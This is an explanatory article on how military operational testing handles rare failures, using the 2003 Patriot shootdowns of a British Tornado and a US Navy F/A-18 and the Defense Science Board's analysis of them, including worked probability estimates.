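# Testing military systems for rare failures: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Defense Science Board's reasoning

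## What do operational testing, fratricide and combat identification mean?

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires guided missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the three men aboard. The military term for such an unintended attack on one's own or allied forces is fratricide, also called friendly fire. Combat identification means preventing it by sorting the objects around a weapon into friends, enemies and bystanders before anyone shoots.

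The Army had fielded Patriot nineteen years before the 2003 shootdowns and had tested upgrades to it since. The shootdowns are therefore a puzzle about testing as much as about air defence.

### Who tests a weapon, and when

Developmental testing happens during design. Engineers check whether the system meets its technical specification, such as whether the radar detects an object of a given size at a given distance or the missile turns as tightly as the contract requires. Operational testing comes later, with ordinary soldiers using the weapon. Congress defines it in the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The section governing these tests, *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, bars the manufacturer's employees from helping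 to conduct the test of a major weapon, except in support work they would also do in combat. A computer simulation or paper analysis alone does not count as an operational test.

Operational testing comes late in the usual Pentagon sequence, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars* as an "irreversible waterfall": detailed requirements first, then development, developmental testing, operational testing, deployment and use. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot, on and off, since the late 1970s. In this sequence, ordinary crews first use the system under realistic conditions when its design is nearly finished, and by then a fault in the basic concept is expensive to undo.

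Before 1971, test agencies often answered to the organisations that developed the weapons, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In 1971 Congress began to require reports on operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to give operational tests to field commands independent of the developers.

The Pentagon's operational test office, led by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), now oversees those commands. The President appoints the Director, a civilian, with the Senate's consent. Before the operational test of a major weapon can begin, the Director must approve the plan and its funding in writing. Afterwards the Director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The *Test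 and Evaluation Guide* (2016) from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), the Pentagon's school for weapons buyers, adds survivability as a third criterion.

A manufacturer first builds a weapon in small numbers, a stage called low-rate initial production. By law, the Pentagon may not move a major weapon beyond that stage until the initial operational test is complete and Congress has the Director's report, but the report need not be favourable. The Pentagon may also send a weapon into operational use before the production decision, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable. Since December 2025 the law has exempted some programmes from the initial operational test, chiefly new software-related ones and others that the Secretary designates.

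In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut from 94 staff to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

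### What an operational test is designed to answer

According to DOT&E's *FY 2005 Annual Report* (2005), the office's guiding question is to what degree "a unit equipped with these systems" can accomplish its missions and tasks. The military service buying the weapon supplies the criteria. An air-defence unit's mission is to destroy incoming threats, so testers launch targets at it and count the hits. The report's introduction has three sentences on Patriot, all about whether its missiles intercepted their intended targets.

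The rate of fratricide, or how often a unit fires on its own side, needs a different denominator from the rate of mission success. Testers measure mission success per enemy engaged. They would have to measure fratricide per exposure, meaning each occasion on which the failure could occur, such as each time a Patriot battery observes a friendly aircraft. A test with a dozen target missiles and a handful of friendly aircraft gives useful information about the first rate and almost none about the second. The two rates also differ in size. A few dozen shots can distinguish a weapon that hits nine times in ten from one that hits six times in ten, but a failure that occurs once in a million observations will almost certainly not appear in a test of that size.

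A system can therefore do well by one measure and badly by the other in the same month. A Defense Science Board task force reviewed Patriot's record in Iraq and judged the missile defence a "substantial success" in the same short summary that discussed the fratricides (Defense Science Board, 2005).

The law allows testers to count shots at friendly aircraft. The Director may add any finding about operational capabilities that seems appropriate, and a service could write a fratricide limit into its requirements. The main obstacle is that there are too few trials. In 2005 DOT&E described live forces dedicated to operational tests as extremely scarce. The services' test agencies were combining tests with training exercises to save resources, and too often the training objectives took priority over the test objectives.

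### How a Patriot battery handled an object in 2003

A Patriot battery, or fire unit, has a radar, a control station and a set of launchers. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an air-defence handbook, lists eight launchers per battery, plus generators and an antenna mast. Each launcher holds four of the older PAC-2 missiles, which explode near the target, or sixteen of the newer PAC-3 missiles, which hit it directly. The control station is a truck-mounted shelter containing the weapons computer and the operators' consoles. Several batteries report to a battalion headquarters, where an officer called the tactical director oversees them and has data links to the rest of the air-defence network.

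The radar searches its part of the sky and detects an object. The computer opens a track, a record of that object, and updates it with each new radar return. It uses the track to work out the object's altitude, speed and trajectory.

Next the computer classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. It has no picture of the object, so it compares the object's behaviour with stored rules. An anti-radiation missile would descend fast towards the battery, but an aircraft coming in to land can do the same. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the rules for anti-radiation missiles in 2003 were "very broad" because they were based on the many types available worldwide. Narrower rules would catch fewer friendly aircraft by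 mistake but would miss some unfamiliar missiles. Assigning a track to the wrong type of object is called misclassification.

The battery separately checks whether the object is friendly using IFF (identification friend or foe). It sends a coded radio question, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. IFF has several modes. In Iraq, all coalition aircraft used Mode 1, which is unencrypted. Mode 4, the encrypted military standard at the time, made it much harder for an enemy to fake a reply. Its successor is Mode 5.

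A correct IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves very little. Enemy aircraft and missiles do not reply, but neither does a friendly aircraft whose IFF equipment has lost power or holds the wrong code. A battery may also get no reply because nobody has loaded the current codes into its own interrogator. Yet the Ministry of Defence lists the lack of an IFF response among the characteristics Patriot used to recognise a hostile missile. A broken transponder therefore removed the evidence that an aircraft was friendly and also gave it one of the characteristics of a threat.

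The crew see the outcome as a symbol on a screen. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes these symbols as the computers' conclusions. When an operator sees the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, the system has already classified the object as one.

The next step depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, Hawley explains, the system will not fire until a human operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it will fire unless an operator stops it. Another U.S. Army manual lists a separate automatic or manual setting for identification, so "automatic" on its own can be ambiguous. After launch, the radar and computer steer the missile towards the target until the missile's own seeker picks it up. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

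### Why designers gave the machine so much to do

A tactical ballistic missile, such as the Iraqi Scud, is a rocket for use within a theatre of war. Its motor burns out early, and it falls on its target along a high arc at several times the speed of sound. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions. It threatens a Patriot crew directly because the battery has to transmit radar signals to detect targets.

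The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and a crew could have less if several missiles arrived together. In that time, the crew or the computer has to predict each missile's path, choose a launcher and fire early enough for the interceptor to get there. Hawley considers the details of a ballistic missile engagement too complex and too fast for humans to direct one by one, and he still defends a high level of automation against a mass attack.

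Hawley objects to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told him that its logic derived from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Friendly pilots do not fly that high, but many fly at the lower altitudes where Patriot works. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, the official guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to engage ballistic missiles, crews used the automatic mode against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it. Much of this is Hawley's recollection, and he had been arguing against the automatic mode since before the 2003 war. But the Defense Science Board supports the central fact, describing Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic" and observing that such a design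 suits heavy missile attacks.

### What the Defense Science Board is

The Defense Science Board is a federal committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense. It has no command authority, so the Army was free to accept or ignore its Patriot recommendations. According to a notice at the front of the Board's Patriot summary, the contents do not necessarily represent the official position of the Department of Defense.

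"Outside" here means outside the government, not necessarily outside the defence industry. Retired Marine general Michael Williams and William Delaney of MIT Lincoln Laboratory co-chaired the Patriot task force. Other members were consultants or worked for firms such as General Dynamics and SAIC. Between August 2003 and June 2004 they heard from the Army and Air Force investigators, from US Central Command, and from Raytheon, which builds Patriot. The full report is classified. The public summary, dated January 2005, has three pages of text, so its readers cannot check most of the evidence behind the task force's judgements.

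The Defense Science Board may not keep its own name much longer. In January, the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced that Hegseth had ordered the Board merged with the younger Defense Innovation Board. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) gave the Defense Science Board's age as 70 years.

### Frequent faults, rare faults and rare combinations

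People who call the shootdowns "rare failures" can mean different things, and what testing could have done about them depends on which meaning applies. Some invented numbers help show the difference.

If IFF failed on one flight in ten, twenty test flights would have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of exposing the problem at least once, and testers could fairly be blamed for missing such a frequent fault.

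Now suppose that a rare software fault makes the system classify an aircraft as a missile only at one unusual combination of speed, height and angle, which occurs once in a million observations. If each of the twenty flights gives one observation, the chance of seeing the fault is about one in fifty thousand. Taking more care over those flights would not help much. Testers would need far more trials, or a way to look for the fault without waiting for it to appear.

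Tests can reveal several frequent faults and still miss the rare combination of them that causes a shootdown. For example, a shootdown might require three ordinary things at once: IFF gets no reply, the aircraft's path happens to fit the rules for a missile, and the battery has lost contact with its headquarters. If each has a probability of one in ten and they are independent, all three coincide about once in a thousand flights. Twenty test flights would have only about a 2 per cent chance of catching the combination, but roughly a two in three chance of showing each of the three faults at least once. The testers would then report three tolerable problems and no shootdown. Over ten thousand wartime flights, the same combination would occur about ten times.

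Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the faults are independent, but often one condition causes several of them. If a single missing radio link both cuts the battery off from headquarters and leaves it without the right IFF codes, two of the three faults occur together, and all three coincide once in a hundred flights instead of once in a thousand. The British inquiry suspected a similar link in the Tornado case. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, which limited the crew's view of the airspace and might also have made it harder for them to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

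That inquiry named eight contributory factors, and the Board described "a complex chain of events and failures", often with too little data to establish exact causes. Both descriptions suggest a combination of causes, more strongly for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. If that is right, the chain could have been made less likely without anyone seeing all of it in a test. In the invented example, cutting IFF failures from one flight in ten to one in a hundred makes the shootdown ten times rarer, even if the three faults have never occurred together on a test range.

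## What happened in the three Patriot incidents of 2003?

Three friendly-fire incidents involved Patriot batteries in the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq. A battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March. The next day an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar. On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The Tornado case is by far the best documented, because the Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry with reasons for each finding. Much of the detail about the other two incidents comes from journalists, some of whom relied on unnamed soldiers.

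### The Tornado

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. British documents date the loss to 22 March because it was still 23:48 UTC that day. Both men aboard died instantly. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

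The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missile attack. According to the Ministry of Defence, its crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may open fire, allowed them to shoot at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and they fired.

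The Tornado might have survived if the crew had waited. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had trained against generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and its training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board also thought the classification rules should have been much tighter, to fit the known Iraqi threat.

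The reason the Tornado did not answer is less certain. Following normal procedure, ground crew tested only its Mode 4 before engine start, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft logged no fault. The navigator checked the switches at the right times, and the board ruled out external damage and the possibility that he had turned the equipment off. But it found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF question during the mission. The board concluded that the equipment had a fault the crew did not know about, most likely a power supply failure, since some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning.

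The board judged that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. It was more cautious about the other factors, saying that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft, and that the lack of Mode 1 codes in the battery's interrogator made the accident more probable. The Mode 1 finding does not fit well with the power supply theory. If the failure disabled the whole transponder, it would not have answered in Mode 1 either, and the codes would have made no difference.

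The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. Those procedures did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles. The board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if the procedures had done so. A procedure also existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure, and the written instructions on flying without IFF were misleading.

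US Central Command, which directed American forces in the war, reached a narrower conclusion. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board did not dispute that the crew had obeyed their rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes. The difference affects the remedy, because repairing a transponder would leave the same rules in place for the next aircraft whose IFF failed. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the British findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame".

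### How one silent transponder defeated several safeguards

McCarthy (2013) reanalyzed the Tornado case in his MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. He used STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process), an accident model developed by his supervisor, Nancy Leveson. Conventional investigations look for a chain of events in which one failure causes the next. Leveson objects that bad interactions between components can also cause accidents, even when every component works as designed.

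Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. At each level of an organisation, some person or machine has to enforce limits on the level below. This controller needs a way to give commands, feedback on what happens, and an accurate model of what it controls, which she calls a process model. She argues that most accidents happen when the process model is wrong.

McCarthy begins with three hazards: a friendly aircraft is within range of a battery, nobody identifies it as friendly, and the battery engages it. He accepts that commanders cannot remove the first, since the war required aircraft and batteries in the same area, so protection depends on identifying aircraft and holding fire. He then works upwards from the battery and the aircraft, through the battalion headquarters and the RAF air wing, to the land and air commands and the combined headquarters in Qatar. At each level he looks for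 the controls that failed and, at most levels, for what people mistakenly believed.

The Tornado's crew thought their IFF was working because it had passed its check and the switches were set correctly. The air wing assumed that the pilots would hear of any fault that developed in flight. The battery's crew thought Mode 4 was enough to identify friendly aircraft. The battalion, McCarthy suggests, may have let the battery operate on its own because it too was counting on IFF. Each assumption was fairly reasonable by itself, but they all depended on the same piece of equipment in the Tornado, and they all became false when it failed without a warning. This common cause illustrates one of Leveson's complaints about conventional risk calculations, that they treat the events leading to an accident as independent.

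A battalion normally uses a data link to send each battery its IFF codes and settings suited to the local threat. Without the link, the crew lacked both the codes and narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The voice relay through a neighbouring battery was too slow to settle an identification within a minute, but McCarthy faults the battalion for not using it beforehand to pass on narrower criteria, which the crew could have entered by hand.

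His facts about the accident come from the British summary and the Defense Science Board's report, so the thesis is not independent evidence of what happened. He adds some details that are in neither source and gives no citation for them, including the claim that letting the battery operate without the link was a conscious decision. He also attributes the gap in the crew's training to the battalion headquarters, although the British board did not identify who was responsible. The thesis is more useful for showing how the known causes could have reinforced each other.

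### The F-16

On Monday 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, tracking that one aircraft closely. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Fox News reported the next day from a Central Command briefing. The weapon was an AGM-88, an American anti-radiation missile. The day before, another Patriot crew had mistaken a friendly jet for an anti-radiation missile.

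Stars and Stripes identified the aircraft as an F-16CJ "Wild Weasel", a version equipped to hunt air-defence radars, and reported that the pilot attacked after his warning indicators reacted. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot could have mistaken the Patriot's radar for an Iraqi one. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, *The Unseen War*, reports that the Air Force also insisted he had not known it was a Patriot. Patriot radars had regularly locked on to other pilots, some of whom had dropped chaff (material that confuses radar), manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft to help get the battery to stop. One F-16 pilot said that at least the damaged radar could no longer target them.

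Reports conflict about what happened at the Patriot battery. The Los Angeles Times reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and the radar mistook the F-16 for an enemy. StrategyPage (2003) also reported that the crew was sheltering, from Iraqi mortar fire, but said the software apparently recognised the F-16 as friendly from its IFF signal. None of the three names a source. In Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), an unnamed official said there were no casualties because the radar stood some distance from the main battery.

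It remains unclear what the Patriot display showed, how long either side had to act, and whether the battery would have fired. Central Command's spokesman could not say whether the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed, but he said that everyone involved had "executed according to their training". If he was right, two American units could end up fighting each other even when everyone followed their training.

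### The F/A-18

A Patriot shot down Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala, in central Iraq, as he flew one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Central Command gives the date as 2 April, and its first statement, carried in Space Daily's *Patriot missile may have downed missing warplane* (2003), put the loss at about 11:30 that night. Aviation Safety Network's user-contributed entry, *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, gives 00:45 local time on 3 April. That would still be the evening of 2 April in UTC, which may explain the different dates.

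Central Command released a summary of its findings in December 2004, twenty months after White's death. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery first mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the Information Coordination Center, the command post for several batteries. Staff there designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front line detected the jet and made the same mistake. Its crew concluded that the missile was aimed at them and the troops they were defending. With each report, the operators and the center's staff grew more confident that the missile was real.

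The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries of the same design watching the same aircraft can make the same error for the same reason. The case also shows that communication does not always correct a mistake. The battery in the Tornado incident had lost its data link, so nobody could correct it, but this battery was in contact with its command centre and the contact strengthened its mistake.

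Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, described what the crew of the second battery saw. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion earlier in the war and relied on unnamed Army sources for his account of the shootdown. They told him that the display showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery, and that several batteries appeared to be tracking it. The crew could have pressed a tab to see the target's speed, which would have distinguished a jet from a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. Riggs says only that seconds remained before the predicted impact.

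It is not clear that anyone gave an order to fire. The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial and partly rewritten copy of an NBC report, quotes Central Command's summary as describing an order to bring the battery "to launch status". The missiles were then launched. The article adds that this step violated proper procedures but gives no details. Riggs's sources also described an order to bring the launchers up, which set off an automatic launch. If they were right, the officer who gave that order in effect fired the missiles, whether he meant to or not. White reported two flashes and tried to evade, but the missiles reached him in less than ten seconds, Navy officials told his father.

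White's companion in the other F/A-18 may also have nearly been shot down. Riggs's sources said that a battery about 100 miles further south saw the second jet's symbol change from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet returned safely. If the story is accurate, it is strong evidence that misclassification alone was not enough to cause a shootdown, because a crew in the same battalion on the same night, with a little more time, recognised that something was wrong.

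Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators or the equipment mistook a jet for a much faster missile. Riggs had watched the battalion's screens show missiles that did not exist, and had seen a Raytheon employee burst into its operations centre shouting at soldiers not to shoot at what turned out to be a Navy F/A-18. John Pike of the research group GlobalSecurity.org suggested to Riggs that reports from many radars had confused the computers. This is plausible, but the records needed to test it may not exist, since Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Riggs is also inconsistent about the Tornado. He writes in one place that it appeared on Patriot screens as a ballistic missile and in another that it appeared as a cruise missile, and the British inquiry contradicts both. Neither Riggs nor the Post reports whether White's IFF replied.

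The military's changes suggest which causes it took seriously. During the war, according to Trench Art, commanders barred crews from putting their launchers on fully automatic and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. In a briefing described by Government Executive, the Army urged crews to operate the system manually and avoid isolated batteries. It also warned that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened crews' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported new satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software to classify aircraft and missiles better.

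### The conditions behind each shootdown

The conditions below combined to cause the two shootdowns. For some of them, investigators concluded only that the aircraft would probably have survived without them. The Tornado's list omits the missing Mode 1 codes because a transponder without power could not have responded to them.

For the Tornado:

- The approach procedures took the jet within range of a Patriot battery, and its descent matched the computer's broad rules for an anti-radiation missile. The British board established both.
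- The jet's Mode 4 IFF did not reply. This is established, but a power supply failure is only the most likely reason.
- The aircrew did not know about the fault, so they could not follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. This is also established.
- The battery's crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board considered it likely that a better one would have helped them.
- The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they fired before the jet's path changed. Both facts are established, but it is only probable that waiting would have led the computer to reclassify the jet.

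For the F/A-18:

- Two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Central Command established this but did not publicly explain it.
- The command centre accepted the first report, and the second battery's report seemed to confirm it. This is established.
- The second battery's crew believed that the missile was coming at them. This is established as well.
- Nobody checked the target's speed in time. This comes from Riggs's unnamed sources.
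- The battery went to launch status in breach of procedure. That is Central Command's finding, as NBC News Clone reports it, while the automatic launch that followed rests on Riggs's sources.

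## How did the Defense Science Board explain the shootdowns?

The Defense Science Board's task force attributed the shootdowns to three weaknesses in the coalition's air defence: poor electronic identification, poor sharing of information between units, and a Patriot design that relied too much on the computer. It also noted that so many friendly aircraft flew past so many batteries that even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

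### What the task force had to judge

Michael Wynne, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, commissioned the study in June 2003, according to SpaceNews. The task force was to examine equipment, logistics, doctrine, training and personnel management, and to understand the causes of all the fratricide incidents, according to the Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005). It also had to judge whether the Army could build the lessons of Iraq into Patriot and its planned successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System, and concluded that the Army could.

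The task force held seven meetings. It heard from the investigators, the manufacturer, the National Security Agency on the security of Mode 4, and Navy engineers on Mode 5. An analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses briefed it three times. The published list of briefings includes none from the operational test office.

The Board posted its short summary in early March 2005. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org told MIT Technology Review that the unclassified material was "pretty vague", and members of the Board declined interviews.

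### The verdict on missile defence

The "substantial success" was against ballistic missiles. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. The task force had enough data from other sensors to count eight of the engagements as successes, and it judged the ninth a probable success. The U.S. Army claimed all nine as successes. Vasquez (2021) recounts in *NETCOM Remembers* that one of the nine missiles was heading for the coalition's ground headquarters in Kuwait while its commander was in a meeting there.

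Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, which summarises a history by the Army's air-defence command. Patriot engaged nine of them. Of the other 14, four flew outside its range and one exploded soon after launch. The history gives no official explanation for why Patriot did not engage the remaining nine, though it implies that at least three were not heading for anything important. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles.

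The Board's verdict therefore covers Patriot's narrow job in Iraq. Its crews were to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft, even Iraqi ones.

### Three shortfalls

The first shortfall was combat identification. The Board wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" and that this was no surprise, because it had done the same in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Philip Coyle, the former head of operational testing, offered an explanation, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*: the Pentagon had not treated identification systems as being as important as expensive, highly visible programmes.

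The second was situational awareness, meaning how much each unit knew about what was in the air. Radar aircraft (AWACS) and Navy ships with the Aegis air-defence system were also watching the sky. The Board found that the systems lacked the communication links, the ability to match tracks from different sensors and the overall design needed to share data, although military planners tended to assume that they all exchanged and matched their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone". Its closest contact was its battalion headquarters, and that connection was sometimes weak.

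According to the U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, Patriot sites in different parts of the theatre did not share what they knew about anomalies. A crew that had seen a false missile appear and vanish could have warned the others. This lack of communication explains the Tornado shootdown better than that of the F/A-18, in which, The Washington Post reported, two batteries and a command centre were in touch and all made the same mistake.

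The third shortfall was in Patriot's operating procedures, displays and software, which the Board thought suited a heavy missile attack but matched conditions in Iraq poorly. Raytheon's spokesman told SpaceNews the report validated that the system had performed as designed. The public summary does say that the battalions operated reliably, but it counts the design among the shortfalls.

Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown supports the Board on this point. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April the battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and set off the automatic launch that Riggs's sources also described. Commanders had added a human decision to the process, but the director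 either did not know or did not remember that this order would launch missiles.

### The remedies

The Board recommended finding and fixing the fault in Mode 4, improving situational awareness, and giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training. It also recommended extra protection for aircraft, such as safe return corridors, agreed routes home where Patriot crews expect friendly traffic.

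Unlike IFF, a corridor can protect an aircraft whose transponder has failed without warning. But planners have to account for the batteries when they draw it, and the Tornado was following published return procedures that did not. The batteries also need to know where the corridor is. The air command estimated that it managed about 1,200 airspace measures a day and changed the governing order about twelve times a day, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical report on the air campaign. A battery without a data link would have struggled to keep up with these changes, so corridors partly depend on the Board's second remedy.

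Experts disagreed about operator control. Coyle told SpaceNews that crews could probably have a larger role in firing decisions without adding much time. Hawley is more doubtful. He argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment, and that a badly trained crew makes any automated system fully automatic in practice. The Tornado shootdown supports him, since the Patriot crew decided to fire based on the computer's information. Extra control helps most when operators have an independent way to check the computer, and enough time and training to use it.

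Restricting when a battery may fire can also reduce the protection it provides. After the second shootdown, Hawley writes, the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war, though Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles.

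### Millions of opportunities

The Board reasoned that because the coalition had made 41,000 flights and deployed 60 fire units, Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even "very-low-probability failures" could lead to fratricide.

The Board did not show its arithmetic or publish a probability of failure. Multiplying the number of flights by the number of fire units gives 2.46 million possible pairings. The calculations below illustrate the Board's reasoning but are not its estimates.

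Let N be the number of pairings and p the probability that any one of them ends in a shootdown. The expected number of shootdowns is Np. To find the chance of at least one, start with the chance that a single pairing passes safely, which is 1 − p. If the pairings are independent, all of them pass safely with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one shootdown is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With N at 2.46 million:

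| Probability per pairing (p) | Expected shootdowns | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.025 | 2% |

At this exposure, a failure with odds of one in a million would probably happen at least once in a month of war. Even at odds of one in ten million, the chance of losing an aircraft would be more than one in five.

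Running the calculation backwards, from two shootdowns in 2.46 million pairings, gives an estimate for p of about 8 in 10 million. But two events are very little evidence. If shootdowns occur independently at a constant rate, a 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from about 1 in 10 million to 3 in a million, a thirtyfold range.

### How well the calculation fits the war

The 2.46 million is an upper limit on the pairings, because no aircraft flew past every battery. Vasquez reports that Patriot forces were spread across eight countries and about 1.4 million square miles. The number of batteries is also uncertain. The Board counted up to 40 American fire units and 22 from coalition partners, while Vasquez gives just over 40 in all, including eight from the coalition.

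The count of flights is more certain, but it includes many that were probably at little risk. The U.S. Air Force recorded 41,404 flights over 30 days. Tankers and transport aircraft made more than 16,000 of these, and many would have had no reason to fly near the forward batteries. But the total also leaves out special operations flights and Army helicopters.

If, hypothetically, the average flight came within view of three batteries instead of sixty, the number of pairings would fall to 123,000 and the estimate of p would rise twentyfold, to about 1 in 60,000. A battery also updates each track many times as an aircraft passes, and could misclassify it at each update. Counting every update as an exposure would make N far larger and p far smaller. The product of N and p stays at about two however exposures are counted, because two aircraft were lost. A probability of "one in a million" is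 therefore unclear unless it is stated with what counts as an exposure.

The probability also changed during the war. The Air Force's count runs from 19 March to 18 April, and the F/A-18 was lost on 2 April, about halfway through. According to Hawley, no Patriot fired after that, so nearly all the risk fell in the first half of the period. The expected number can still be calculated by adding the separate probabilities for each pairing, even if the failures are related.

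The formula for the chance of at least one shootdown assumes that failures are independent, but in Iraq they came in clusters. With its transponder dead, the Tornado could not identify itself to any battery it passed, and two batteries mistook the same F/A-18 for a missile. If failures always came in pairs, 2.46 expected failures would mean 1.23 expected pairs, and the chance of at least one shootdown would fall from 91 to 71 per cent. For the same average number of failures, clustering makes both no shootdowns and several shootdowns more likely.

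Hawley writes that in the F/A-18 shootdown, electromagnetic interference created a missile track with no real object behind it. The Patriot missile flew towards this track, searched for a target with its own seeker and found the jet. Central Command's investigators instead said publicly that operators had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. But the Arms Control Association reports that the air-defence command's history also named interference as a possible contributor to one shootdown. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that closely spaced batteries had picked up each other's radar signals.

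If interference was the cause, exposure should be measured by the number of false missiles that appeared near friendly aircraft, which could grow much faster than the number of batteries. Going from three radars within range of each other to six raises the number of pairs that might interfere from three to fifteen. Multiplying flights by fire units would not account for this faster growth. MIT Technology Review reports that the Board suggested Patriot was "overdeployed", but the summary says only that the deployment was large.

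These objections make any precise estimate of p less reliable. The Board's basic point still holds, since it requires only a large number of opportunities and a failure that is possible at each one. But the argument cannot establish that the failure was rare per observation, because a more frequent failure with fewer real opportunities would explain two shootdowns equally well.

### Per flight or per shot

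Patriot shot down two friendly jets in 41,000 flights, or about one per 20,000 flights. But it fired on only eleven targets, nine missiles and the two jets, so 18 per cent of its engagements were fratricides.

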